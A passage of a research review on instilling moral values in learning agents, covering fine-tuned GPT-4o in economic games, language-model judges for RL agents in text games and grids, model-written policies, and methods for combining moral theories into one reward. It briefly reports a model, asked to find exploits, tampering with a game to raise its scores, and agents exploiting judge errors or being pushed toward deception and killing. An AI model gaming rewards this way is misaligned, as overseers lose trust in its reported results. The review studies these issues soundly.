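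Lu and colleagues also fitted a broader utility function to the choices, to see which values best explained them. The moral agent's estimated k was 0.41, up from 0.05 for GPT-4o and fairly close to the 0.5 built into its examples. The rational agent's estimate also rose, to 0.17, when it should have been zero. Both agents kept part of GPT-4o's apparent dislike of earning more than the other player, which neither set of examples contained. The researchers treat these numbers as summaries of behaviour and do not claim that the model computes a utility function.

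The training also had effects outside the games that the formula doesn't obviously predict. The researchers had the models set prices as two competing sellers. With prompts that encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o charged nearly as much as a monopolist, the rational agent charged less, and the moral agent charged least. With prompts that stressed competition, the moral agent charged less than the equilibrium price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price. Low prices benefit customers, but a Kantian concern between the two sellers would favor the monopoly price, since each would earn most if both charged it. The fine-tuned model may have learned a wider idea of moral conduct from the explanations in its training examples, or a preference for low numbers, or something else. Because the low prices don't follow from the stated values, they are weak evidence that the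 model holds those values.

Supervised examples and moral rewards therefore have a similar problem. Both specify a value exactly and test it in a narrow family of games, but the resulting model's choices match the value only in some cases. Lu and colleagues varied the payoffs in training, which is probably why one of their agents could treat two prisoner's dilemmas differently. Tennant and colleagues trained each model on a single payoff table, so it could earn its reward without reading the numbers.

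### When the starting model leaves nothing to correct

The moral agent's resemblance to the original GPT-4o points to a problem that grows as developers make models more agreeable. A reward can only change moves that the model sometimes makes. For a choice between two moves, the average policy gradient with respect to the log odds of cooperating is p(1 − p) times the difference in reward, where p is the probability of cooperating. With a difference of 3 points, the gradient is 0.75 when p is 0.5, 0.14 when p is 0.95, and 0.03 when p is 0.99. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) reports this problem in a 27-billion-parameter model that already cooperated in over 95 per cent of rounds, so the moral reward seldom applied. Moral training also lowered the model's accuracy on an ethics test by about 11 percentage points.

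GRPO's rescaling would increase a rare defection's effect on training, but only if the batch contains one. A model that cooperates 99 per cent of the time will produce no defections in about 72 per cent of batches of 32 rounds. Even without a defection, the KL penalty and random variation between batches still affect the weights.

The expression p(1 − p) is just as small when p is close to zero. Lu and colleagues found that two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in these games, except by accepting ultimatum offers. A penalty for defecting would apply to nearly every move such a model makes, so the algorithm would rarely have a better move to compare with. Worked examples have an advantage here because they can show the model a move it would hardly ever try, which is how 400 of them could take GPT-4o from 98 per cent cooperation to none.

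This makes it especially important to measure cooperation before moral training. If the starting model already cooperates with tit-for-tat in nearly every round, we would expect the same rate afterwards even if the reward taught it nothing. Researchers would be more likely to see an effect if they trained the model in situations where it sometimes gives in to temptation, such as under the threat of bankruptcy in MoralSim, because there would be more behavior to correct.

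## Can a language model tell a separate learning agent which actions are wrong?

A hand-written moral reward works when the designer can specify the wrong act in advance, such as defecting against a player who has just cooperated. In a more complex environment, an agent can do thousands of things, too many to write a rule for each. A language model can score an act from a description, even if no programmer foresaw the act. The agent that learns from these scores is a separate program, often a small network or a table of numbers.

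### A conscience for text adventures

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, built an early version of such a system for 25 text adventures that Infocom made in the 1980s. The player types short commands and earns points for solving puzzles. The games often ignore bad behaviour and sometimes reward it. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral by the researchers' labels. Over six months, a team of students read more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelled each morally relevant event with a severity from 1 to 3. They counted an act as immoral if it was bad in some respect, even if something else might outweigh it.

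The judge was RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that had no access to these labels. The researchers had fine-tuned it on everyday scenarios from ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements. It received each possible command as a sentence beginning with "I" and scored how immoral the act was.

The learner used Q-learning, which estimates the total score the agent can expect if it takes a given action and plays well afterwards. This estimate is the action's value. Just before each choice, the program compared the judge's score for each action with a fixed threshold and, if the score was higher, subtracted 10 from the action's value, which in practice banned the action. Subtracting an amount proportional to the judge's raw score worked less well, because an uncertain judge then changed the value of every action, including harmless ones.

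The researchers also tried the more familiar method of reward shaping, which took 0.5 points from the agent's reward after each act that the judge labeled immoral. This penalty affects the agent's choices only after it has committed the act and learned from the result, whereas a subtraction at the moment of choice works the first time an immoral act is available. But Q-learning also carries the lost reward back to earlier decisions, so the agent can learn to avoid a room where the only way forward is theft.

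| Source of moral guidance | Immorality per episode | Remaining points earned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Judge, through the reward | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Judge, at the moment of choice | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Correct labels, through the reward | 1.26 | 3.64 |
| Correct labels, at the moment of choice | 0.13 | 3.52 |

*Immorality is the summed severity of the acts that harmed others.*

The judge cut average immorality by 39 per cent, from 3.13 to 1.90, when it intervened as the agent chose an action. Hendrycks and colleagues write 64 per cent in their text, which doesn't match these averages. They may have divided the reduction by 1.90 instead of 3.13. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, with Starcross and Moonmist accounting for about half of the total reduction. The judge reduced immorality roughly two fifths as much as the correct labels did. It was a weak judge, with 63.4 per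 cent accuracy on a hard set of commonsense moral questions.

Penalizing a wrong action when the agent chooses seems to work better than shaping the reward, but the penalties compared also differ in size. If a theft is worth 5 points, subtracting 0.5 from its reward leaves it attractive, while subtracting 10 from its estimated value does not.

The guidance barely reduced the agents' progress, but they made little progress anyway, earning under 4 per cent of the available points. The experts finished the games with an average immorality of 14.12, even though they took few unnecessary immoral actions. A player who got much further than the agents would therefore probably have to choose between points and good conduct.

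### When the learner is good at the game

That choice does appear in MACHIAVELLI, a later collection of 134 text games in which the player picks from listed options. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to score points in ten of the games and corrected them only after training. For each kind of wrong, a small language model estimated how likely each option was to involve it. The program turned these estimates into a second set of probabilities for the options and mixed them with the agent's own. Mixing makes a wrong act less likely but doesn't rule it out. For example, if the agent would lie with probability 0.8 and the second set gives lying 0.1, an equal mixture gives it 0.45.

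| Agent | Points (% of those available) | Ethical violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained for points, equal mixture | 15.6 | 100 |
| Trained for points, moral probabilities only | 11.9 | 95 |
| Trained with a penalty for harmful acts | 27.7 | 106 |

The equal mixture halved the points and reduced violations to the level of random play. An earlier method, shown in the bottom row, subtracts a penalty from action values during training, much as the Infocom agents did. It kept 93 per cent of the points and removed most of the excess violations. Training under a restriction lets an agent look for other ways to score, instead of planning a route that a later restriction blocks.

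The mixture can be more effective than these totals indicate, because each corrected agent targeted only one kind of wrong. An equal mixture aimed at deception reduced it from 142 to 79, compared with 98 for the agent trained with the penalty.

When a wrong is rare, a judge that bans acts outright can also ban many more harmless acts than wrong ones, even if it is fairly accurate. In the MACHIAVELLI data, about 100 choices involve killing and nearly 20,000 do not. The models that Mujtaba and colleagues trained were about 89 per cent accurate on average. A judge with that accuracy on both kinds of choice would catch about 89 of the killings but also ban some 2,200 choices that involve no killing.

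### Scores from a prompt

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) showed in *Reward Design with Language Models* that a language model can judge outcomes from a prompt, without the thousands of labelled examples that fine-tuning takes. They described an objective to GPT-3, asked whether an outcome met it, and turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0 for a small learning agent. Their tests included four one-shot games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, with four objectives: the largest total payoff, equal payoffs, the best result for the worst-off player, and Pareto-optimality (nobody can gain without somebody else losing).

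GPT-3's labels were right 61 per cent of the time, but the trained agents met the objective 88 per cent of the time. Several outcomes can satisfy an objective and an agent needs to find only one, whereas the researchers counted a label as wrong if it included any incorrect outcome. Accuracy dropped for most objectives when the researchers scrambled which moves led to which payoffs. They suspect GPT-3 had seen the standard versions of the games in its training text.

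In these tests the user chose the standard and the model only applied it. When no objective was stated, the model's labels matched the intended objective 19 per cent of the time. The method also doesn't restrict which standard the user can choose. In a small trial with a bargaining game, some of the ten participants asked for a considerate negotiator and others for a stubborn or competitive one. They rated agents trained on their own examples at 3.7 out of 5 on average, against 1.6 for agents trained towards the opposite style. A designer who isn't sure which standard is right needs an additional method, such as AMULED, which combines the verdicts of several moral theories.

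Wang (2024), in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, left more of the judgement to the model. The agent moved around a grid of 100 cells to fetch a key and reach a door, for a reward of 100. GPT-3.5, prompted to answer as "a socially and morally aware person", scored the result of touching each of the other objects on the way from −10 to 10. The score became part of the agent's reward. Before moving, the agent also looked up the scores of neighbouring objects and refused to touch a bad one with a probability equal to the size of its score divided by ten. If a vase had a score of −3, for example, the agent refused to touch it 30 per cent of the time, even before it had learned anything.

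When a vase stood on the shortest path, the trained agent broke it in none of its test episodes, while an ordinary learner broke it 215 times in 300. In another test, the same scores steered the learner away from showering or changing clothes when the prompt described a public place, and towards both when it described a private one.

A harder test had two routes to the door. On one the agent had to kill a person, and on the other it had to break ten vases. GPT-3.5 scored the killing at −10, the lowest score allowed, and each broken vase at −3. The vases add up to −30, so an agent that maximises the total score kills the person. With a floor of −10, breaking even four vases scores worse than killing someone, though each score looks reasonable on its own. To deal with this, Wang also had GPT-3.5 compare whole routes. Every ten episodes the program drew two past routes, asked GPT-3.5 which set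 of consequences was better, and slightly raised the value of each step on the route it picked. GPT-3.5 picked the route with the broken vases, and by the end of training the agent no longer killed anyone.

It is unclear how much the comparisons contributed. The step scores alone should have led the agent to start on the route with the person, but Wang reports that it broke ten vases in almost every early episode. Fifteen people also scored the five events, and GPT-3.5's scores matched their average or fell within their spread for every event except eating in public, which some people pictured on a bus and others in a restaurant. This is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 agrees with human opinion, because a score can fall within a wide spread of answers and still differ from what most people think.

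### How large must the bonus be?

None of these experiments shows how accurate a judge has to be when the learner gains by doing wrong, but we can work it out for the four-player public goods game, in which contributing costs a player 6 tokens. Suppose a program gives the learner a bonus of c tokens whenever the judge approves of its move. If the judge never errs, c must exceed 6 for the learner to gain by contributing.

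If the judge gives the wrong verdict at random in 20 per cent of cases, a contribution earns the bonus 80 per cent of the time and a refusal earns it 20 per cent of the time. On average, contributing then brings in only 0.6c more in bonuses than refusing. For that to exceed 6, c must be above 10. In general, with an error rate of e, the condition is (1 − 2e) × c > 6.

| Random error rate | Bonus must exceed |
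|---|---|
| 0% | 6 |
| 10% | 7.5 |
| 20% | 10 |
| 30% | 15 |
| 40% | 30 |
| 50% | No bonus is enough |

The bonus needed also depends on which errors the judge makes. A judge that overlooks 20 per cent of contributions but never approves a refusal needs a bonus of only 7.5. Larger groups need a larger bonus because contributing costs each player more. In Backmann and colleagues' general payoff formula, each contributed token costs its owner 1 − a/N tokens, where a is the multiplier and N the number of players. With the same multiplier of 1.6 and 100 players, contributing 10 tokens costs 9.84, and a judge with 20 per cent random errors needs a bonus above 16.4.

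Learning would be slow with a bonus just above the threshold. At c = 11 and 20 per cent errors, contributing is better by 0.6 tokens on average, but the bonus for a single move is either 11 tokens or nothing. The learner would need around 430 samples of each move before the average difference reached twice its standard error. At c = 20 the average difference is 6 tokens, and the learner would need only about 14 samples of each move. A designer whose judge makes random errors can therefore compensate by raising the bonus.

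Raising the bonus makes things worse when the judge errs in the same direction every time. If the judge approves of keeping the tokens as prudent and rejects contributions as reckless, a contributor loses 6 + c, so a larger bonus entrenches free-riding.

A partial error of this kind is more likely, and it may not show up in an accuracy score. Suppose a judge is right by the standard of total welfare except after rounds in which nobody contributed, when it approves of keeping the tokens and disapproves of giving them. If a fifth of the test cases follow such rounds, the judge is 80 per cent accurate, the same as the random one. At c = 11, a learner with the random judge does best by contributing in every round, while a learner with the biased judge does best by free-riding only in the rounds that the judge gets wrong, and increasing c does not change that. If all four players learn from the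 biased judge, it approves of their keeping their tokens after any round without contributions, so the group can go on contributing nothing. Learners that start by acting at random, with even odds, would have such a round about once in 16.

Real judges are likely to err more like the biased one. Kwon and colleagues set GPT-3 to answer the same question the same way each time and saved its answers for reuse, so a wrong label stayed wrong throughout training. However accurate a model is on moral questions overall, the reward designer needs to know which ones it gets wrong and whether those errors increase the learner's reward.

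### Letting the model write the policy

A language model can write the agent's policy as a program instead of giving scores. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in two games with ten agents on a grid. In Gathering, agents collect apples that grow back after 25 steps, and they can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival. In Cleanup, a public goods game, waste builds up in a river, and apples grow only while the river is clean enough. An agent loses 1 point each time it fires a cleaning beam and gains 1 point for each apple it picks, so it can free-ride by harvesting while others clean.

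The model wrote a policy in Python, ten copies of the policy played the game for 1,000 steps, and the model then revised the code three times. In one condition, the model saw only its previous code and the average points per agent. In the other, it also saw four social measures with their definitions: efficiency (total points per step), equality (how evenly the agents shared the points), sustainability (how late in the game the agents were still collecting apples) and peace (how many agents stayed in play). The stated goal in both conditions was to get the highest points per agent, and the prompt included the social measures only as information.

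| Game and model | Efficiency, points only | Efficiency, with social measures | Equality, points only | Equality, with social measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 | −0.47 | 0.09 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

*An equality of 1 means that all agents earned the same.*

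Gallego explains the gain in Cleanup by noting that the points are ambiguous. A group can do badly because too few agents clean and the apples stop growing, or because too many clean and the cleaning loses more points than it brings in. Both mistakes can produce the same average points, though they call for opposite corrections. Too little cleaning lowers sustainability and too much lowers equality, so these two measures show which mistake the group is making. Efficiency gave the model no new information, because it is the average points per agent multiplied by ten and divided by 1,000.

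The programs differ as this account predicts. One policy written from points alone allowed only four particular agents to clean, each at a fixed level of pollution. A policy written with the measures assigned more cleaners as pollution rose and moved them to where the beam would remove the most waste. In Gathering, code written with the measures divided the map into territories and never fired the beam, while code written from points alone combined territories with elaborate rules for combat.

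The sizes of these gains are uncertain because each condition had three runs. Gemini's efficiency in Cleanup ranged from 1.16 to 2.57 without the measures and from 1.44 to 3.49 with them.

The design also removes most of the dilemma. All ten agents run the same program, and the model's task is to raise their average reward, so it has no reason to let one copy exploit the others. The agents that clean earn less but cannot refuse to do it. Raising the average is close to rewarding every agent with the group's total, which left the agents that Piche and colleagues trained easy for greedy outsiders to exploit. Gallego leaves groups with different programs to future work, so the experiment shows that a model can organise shared labour, but not that the arrangement would still work with a free-rider in the group.

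Gallego found no sign that the models gamed the points or the measures in these runs. But when he separately asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, it found ways to tamper with the game itself, some of which raised both the points and the social measures.

### Advice during training

Siedler and Gemp (2025), in *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems*, used a language model as an occasional supervisor. Three simulated aeroplanes fight a forest fire, and a shared policy trained with PPO controls their steering and water drops. Every 300 steps, a language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters can give each plane a target. The program then overrides the learned policy for around 200 steps to fly the plane there, and the policy resumes control until the next instruction. The instructions came either from a fixed template that sent planes to the nearest fire or from a language model that wrote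 a strategy in free-form text.

Without guidance, the planes averaged a reward of 238 per episode. Depending on which model translated the instructions into targets, the template raised this to 438 or 376, and the free-form strategies raised it to 372 or 331. Siedler and Gemp write in their abstract that the free-form strategies had the stronger effect, but planes guided by the template scored higher with both models and earned more than twice as much for putting out burning trees. The scores include the steps that the program flew, so they don't show how much the learned policy improved.

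The task is not a moral dilemma, because the three planes share an aim, no duties conflict, and no plane gains by leaving the fire to the others. The experiment is useful here as a test of the arrangement, in which the learner receives occasional advice and trains on what happens while it follows it.

In most recent work that uses language models to guide groups of learners, the learners share a goal. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, had a model write reward programs, trained new agents with a common goal on each one, and reported higher task returns. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) proposes comparing rewards written by models and by experts in several settings, including resource games with social dilemmas, but reports no results. Tests in which a language model guides separate learners through a public goods or commons game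 are hard to find, and Gallego's Cleanup experiment is the closest recent one. The judges described above are also old by current standards, so a test with a 2026 model could give quite different results.

### What the learner keeps

| Arrangement | When the program consults the model | How errors get through | What remains without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the reward | During training | The learner finds acts that the judge overrates | The trained policy, including what it learned from wrong scores |
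| Correction at the moment of choice | Before every move | The best-paid act that the judge misses wins | The agent's own values, which may favour points alone |
| Written policy | Between rounds of testing | Faulty code, or measures that miss the harm | The whole program, which no longer adapts |
| Periodic instructions | At intervals during training | The learner must follow bad instructions too | Whatever it learned from the guided steps |

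The agent is most likely to exploit the judge's mistakes when the judge's score is part of the reward, because the agent tries many acts and repeats whichever ones are rewarded. Correcting the agent when it chooses an act does not reward it for getting harmful acts past the judge, but it has a similar weakness. The agent picks the act with the highest value among those the judge allows, which favours harmful acts that have a high value and sound harmless. The Infocom judge was exposed to this because it was given only the command, and "I open the valve" sounds harmless even if somebody is standing below.

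A learner can also outperform its guide. Kwon's agents satisfied the objective more often than GPT-3 labelled outcomes correctly. But under periodic instructions, a plane would have to fly to the nearest fire whenever instructed, even if it had learned a better plan.

The arrangements differ most once the language model is removed. A learner that trained on the judge's scores keeps its policy, although later training on the game's points alone could weaken it, as training on their own payoffs weakened cooperative habits in language models. The agents that Mujtaba and colleagues corrected keep no improvement, because the correction doesn't change what they learned. Without the moral probabilities, they return to 162 violations. The same method can also make agents behave worse. When the researchers added probabilities that favoured wrongdoing to agents trained with the penalty for harmful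 acts, deception and killing rose almost to the level of agents trained for points alone. An agent that learned good conduct in training can therefore still behave badly if somebody else controls the last step before it acts.

The answer is unknown for periodic instructions. Siedler and Gemp's main results compare planes that receive guidance with planes that never received it, and don't include a score for trained planes after the guidance stops.

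## How can several moral theories be combined into one reward?

A model judge needs a standard to score actions by, but its designer may face moral uncertainty, which means having to act without knowing which moral theory is right. For example, a designer who finds both utilitarianism and deontology plausible still has to give the agent a single reward, even where the two theories recommend opposite actions.

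Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, brought this problem from moral philosophy into reinforcement learning. In their framework each theory has a credence, which is the designer's degree of belief that the theory is right, and the credences add up to one. Each theory also has a choice-worthiness function, which scores every action in every state. The obvious way to combine them is to maximise expected choice-worthiness:

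reward = sum over theories of (credence × choice-worthiness)

An ordinary learning algorithm can then train on the sum, but the scores must all be in the same units to be added.

### Why the scores cannot simply be added

Ecoffet and Lehman tested this on small grid versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit X people. The agent can do nothing or reach a switch that diverts the trolley towards one bystander. In a "double" version, two people stand on the side track, and the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it. A "doomsday" version adds an action that harms a great many people.

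| Version | Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Switch | −1 | −1 |
| Classic | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Double | Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Double | Switch | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday (added to classic) | Trigger doomsday | −300 | −10 |

The utilitarian score counts everyone harmed, and the deontological score counts only harm that the agent causes. With equal credences in the classic version, switching has an expected choice-worthiness of −1 and doing nothing has −X/2, so the agent switches when X is above 2. But deontology doesn't require a score of −1 for switching, since −10 would express the same preference for doing nothing. With a deontological score of −10, switching has an expected choice-worthiness of −5.5, and the agent switches only when X is above 11. This never happened in these experiments because X ranged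 from 1 to 10.

Some deontologists would refuse to say how many deaths are as bad as one violated duty, and a designer who picks a number adds a claim that the theory doesn't contain. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore look for methods in which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the size of the numbers it assigns. They call this the principle of proportional say.

### Letting the theories vote

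The first method, Nash voting, represents each theory with a separate neural network. Every network gets the same voting budget for an episode. At each step it votes for or against each action, which uses up part of its budget, and the agent takes the action with the highest total after the votes are weighted by credence in each theory. The networks train against each other, each optimizing for the best outcome under its own theory.

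This makes the units irrelevant, but the networks learn to vote tactically. With only one decision, each network casts all its votes for the action its theory ranks highest, so the theory with the higher credence wins whether X is 2 or 10. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the stakes of the second were unknown, the networks sometimes saved votes for the second problem, and the stakes then affected the outcome. Nash voting also fails to produce compromises. In the double version, switching avoids the worst outcome under both theories, but the trained agent almost never chose it because neither theory ranked it first.

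The second method, variance voting, removes the tactics by computing the votes directly:

total for an action = sum over theories of credence × (Q − mean Q) ÷ σ

Q is the theory's expected total score if the agent takes that action and then follows the compromise policy. The mean is over the available actions. The σ in the denominator is the typical spread of the theory's Q values across actions, averaged over the states the agent meets. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by 10 also multiplies σ by 10, so the vote stays the same.

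For a single classic trolley decision, with X spread evenly between 1 and 10, σ is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. Utilitarianism then favours switching by (X − 1)/2.6, and deontology opposes it by 1/0.5, or 2. An agent with equal credence in both theories switches when X is above 6.2. In the doomsday version, σ rises to about 140 for utilitarianism and 4.5 for deontology, so utilitarianism favours switching by only (X − 1)/140 and deontology opposes it by 0.22.

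| Method, with equal credences | The agent switches when X is above |
|---|---|
| Expected choice-worthiness | 2 |
| The same, deontological scores × 10 | 11 |
| Variance voting | 6.2 |
| The same, deontological scores × 10 | 6.2 |
| Variance voting with the doomsday action | about 32 |

*Worked from the scores above for a single decision.*

Doomsday is never the best choice under either theory, yet making it available changes what the agent does about the trolley. The extreme option takes up most of the utilitarian vote, leaving little for the trolley decision. Ecoffet and Lehman saw the same effect in training and connect it to Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem implies that a deterministic voting rule that is not a dictatorship must sometimes ignore a unanimous preference or let an irrelevant option change the result. Variance voting respects unanimity, so irrelevant options can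 change its result. Nash voting was immune to the doomsday action, but the researchers suspect, without having proved it, that it sometimes ignores a unanimous preference.

Choosing a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, would avoid the theorem but can be worse. If a theory with 0.1 per cent credence requires pressing a catastrophic button, an agent that picks a theory again at every step has about a 63 per cent chance of pressing the button within 1,000 steps.

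The designer also has to decide what counts as one theory. Suppose deontology has 40 per cent credence and utilitarianism 60, each theory's budget equals its credence, and casting n votes uses n² of the budget. Deontology can then cast 0.63 votes (√0.4) and utilitarianism 0.77 (√0.6). If the designer splits deontology into two variants that agree about the case, with 20 per cent credence each, they can cast 0.45 votes each (√0.2), or 0.89 together, and deontology wins. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving all theories equal budgets and then scaling the votes by credence.

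Sequential decisions create another problem. In another version of the game, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the large man. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that each theory will choose the next action itself. Utilitarianism therefore supports the lie but then loses the vote on the push, so the lie achieves nothing. Learning from the actions that the compromise policy actually takes largely removed this error. These results come from one training run per variant, and some runs never settled, so they are more useful for illustrating the faults than for estimating how often they would occur.

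### Weights that depend on the situation

Credences can vary between situations. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) imagine a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country. It can save either an unconscious patient in the right-hand room or, in the left-hand room, a stock of insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade lasts. The robot can't reliably predict whether it will last, so Szabo and Modgil lower the credence of utilitarianism when evaluating the left-hand room but not the right-hand one.

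If the weights on the theories differ between actions, the combined reward can favor an action that every theory scores lower. In one example, act utilitarianism, which calculates the consequences of each act, scores the left room 1 and the right room 0. Two-level utilitarianism, which normally follows rules, scores them 4 and 3, so the left room scores higher under both theories. The weights are the credences in the two theories, which are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room and 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. The weighted totals are 2.2 for the left room and 2.61 for the right, so the robot goes right.

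Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled, and argue that it isn't necessarily a fault. But the reversal depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores leaves its preferences unchanged but changes the totals to 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. The zero point cancels out only when credences are fixed, so a designer who lets them vary by action has to justify the zero point as well as the units.

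### Five perspectives from one language model

All of these methods need somebody to write down each theory's scores. *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) introduced AMULED, which gets the scores from a language model. Its learner is a small network trained with PPO in two stages.

In the first stage, the network learns a base policy from the task's own reward. In the second, a program describes the current state in words and sends the description to GPT-4o-mini with five instructions. Each instruction assigns full credence to one family of theories: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care or social justice ethics. For each instruction, the model reasons in writing and then assigns each available action a degree of belief, with the beliefs adding up to 1. Under the care instruction, it might assign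 0.7 to moving up, 0.2 to moving right and the rest to the other two directions.

The program combines the five sets of beliefs with a method designed for merging sensor readings. It first measures how much each pair of sets disagrees:

divergence(i, k) = H(average of i and k) − ½H(i) − ½H(k)

H is Shannon entropy, which is zero when all the belief is on one action and largest when the belief is spread evenly. The program averages each perspective's divergence from the other four and turns the results into weights:

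credibility of i = (1 ÷ average divergence of i) ÷ (sum of the same term over all five)

weight of i = credibility of i × exp(H(i)), rescaled so that the weights add up to one

A perspective therefore counts for more if it agrees with the others, and also if it is undecided. The program uses the weights to compute one average set of beliefs and combines that average with itself four times by Dempster's rule. The rule can handle beliefs about groups of actions, but for beliefs about single actions it reduces to multiplying and rescaling:

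combined(a) = m₁(a) × m₂(a) ÷ sum over actions b of m₁(b) × m₂(b)

Since the program multiplies five copies of the same average, the whole step is equivalent to a fifth power:

moral reward for a = average(a)⁵ ÷ sum over actions b of average(b)⁵

The total reward in the second stage is this moral reward minus a KL penalty, with the base policy as the reference and λ in place of β. It doesn't include the task's own reward, so only the KL penalty keeps the agent performing the task. The coefficient λ therefore controls both how much of the task the agent remembers and how strongly the moral reward can change its behavior.

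The moral reward is also never negative, so in a task that ends when the agent reaches its goal, every extra step adds to the total and gives the agent some reason to delay. The KL penalty has to outweigh this incentive too.

### What the agents learned

In the first task, a robot crosses an 8 by 8 grid to fetch milk from the opposite corner. The room contains five crying babies and six sleeping ones. The robot soothes a crying baby or wakes a sleeping one by entering its cell. There are 3,432 shortest paths, so a good route need not take longer. In the second task, a car drives along a five-lane road for 300 steps. It should avoid collisions, change lanes as little as possible, and rescue elderly women trapped in traffic by driving through their positions.

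Dubey and colleagues compared AMULED with hand-written rewards and with what they call human feedback. A program, not people, generated this feedback by following ethical rules the researchers had written, with some randomness.

| Source of moral reward | Finding milk | Driving and rescuing |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | Takes a shortest path and ignores the babies | Avoids collisions well and ignores the women |
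| Hand-written | Best result | More rescues than AMULED, but excessive lane changes and collisions |
| Synthetic "human" feedback | Worse than AMULED | About 10 rescues and 4 collisions |
| AMULED | Close to ideal, with some avoidable mistakes | More rescues than with synthetic feedback, more collisions than the base policy |

In the grid, the hand-written reward was 1 for each crying baby and −1 for each sleeping one, and it outperformed the five-perspective system. On the road, it was 400 for each rescue and 20 for each step without a lane change. The road agent's recklessness is evidence only against this particular ratio, since a designer could lower the 400 and try again. AMULED has the advantage of not requiring a designer to find the right ratio.

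Many of AMULED's mistakes in the grid were spatial. GPT-4o-mini sometimes wrote that a sleeping baby lay to the right and that waking it would be wrong, then moved right because the milk was in that direction, although moving up would have brought it just as close to the milk. The larger GPT-4o handled a similar prompt better. Llama 3.1 70B did well on the road, but the agents it guided didn't reliably reach the milk. Current models would probably make fewer such errors, but the experiment shows that a reward can be wrong even when the moral reasoning behind it is sound.

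The researchers also trained agents on one perspective at a time. In the grid, the care prompt produced what they describe as ideal behaviour on one of the two moral sub-goals. Agents trained with only a general prompt to behave as a moral agent woke more babies and soothed fewer than those trained with the five perspectives. On the road, the consequentialist prompt made the car stay in its lane more and rescue fewer people. This is surprising because consequentialists usually intervene in trolley problems. It is unclear whether the model represented the theory faithfully.

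Dubey and colleagues compared AMULED's method with three simpler ways of combining the beliefs: a majority vote, the highest belief from any perspective, and a plain average. AMULED's method mostly did best on the moral sub-goals, except for lane changes. The highest-belief rule came close in the grid, so the elaborate weighting may have added little there. The scores all measure sub-goals that the researchers chose in advance. They leave it to future work to ask people or ethicists whether they approve of the agents' decisions.

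Neither task includes other players pursuing their own interests. The babies and the trapped women have needs but make no choices, and no one gains by exploiting a considerate agent. AMULED would face a new difficulty in the four-player public goods game, because its consequentialist prompt includes both utilitarianism, which recommends contributing, and ethical egoism, which recommends keeping the tokens. The answer for that perspective would depend on which of the two theories the model happened to emphasise.

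### Testing the aggregation

Suppose there are only two actions and all five perspectives give the first a belief of 0.6. The average is 0.6, and raising the averages to the fifth power and normalizing changes it to 0.6⁵ ÷ (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), or about 0.88. With four actions and the remaining 0.4 spread evenly over the other three, the result is about 0.998.

This is reasonable if the five beliefs come from independent sources, as Dempster's rule assumes. Five witnesses who each lean the same way for separate reasons are better evidence than one. But all five perspectives come from GPT-4o-mini reading the same description, so they are likely to share its mistakes. If the model misjudges which cell the sleeping baby is in, it may do so five times, and the program will count each repetition as further evidence. At the extreme, if the five answers are one judgement repeated, the combined belief should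 still be 0.6.

The sharpening affects how far the policy moves. If AMULED is applied to a base policy that contributes in one public goods round in a hundred, the odds of contributing must be multiplied by 99 to become even. Under the formula for penalised training, this requires λ, the weight on the penalty for leaving the base policy, to be below about 0.17 with the sharpened rewards of 0.88 and 0.12, and below about 0.04 with the unsharpened 0.6 and 0.4. Overconfidence in the aggregation therefore has about the same effect as dividing λ by four.

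The formula also fails when all five sets of beliefs are identical, because every divergence is then zero and the credibility calculation divides by zero. A working program needs a special rule for this case.

Dempster's rule has a different weakness when sources conflict. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 per cent sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1 per cent chance. A second doctor is 99 per cent sure of concussion and also gives a tumour a 1 per cent chance. The rule multiplies their beliefs, which gives zero for meningitis and concussion and 0.0001 for the tumour. It then rescales the results to sum to one, which makes the tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

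AMULED avoids this result because it averages before it multiplies. The average is 0.495 for each of the two main diagnoses and 0.01 for the tumour. Combining that average with itself leaves the tumour at about 0.0002. With only two sources the weights are equal, so averaging alone solves the problem.

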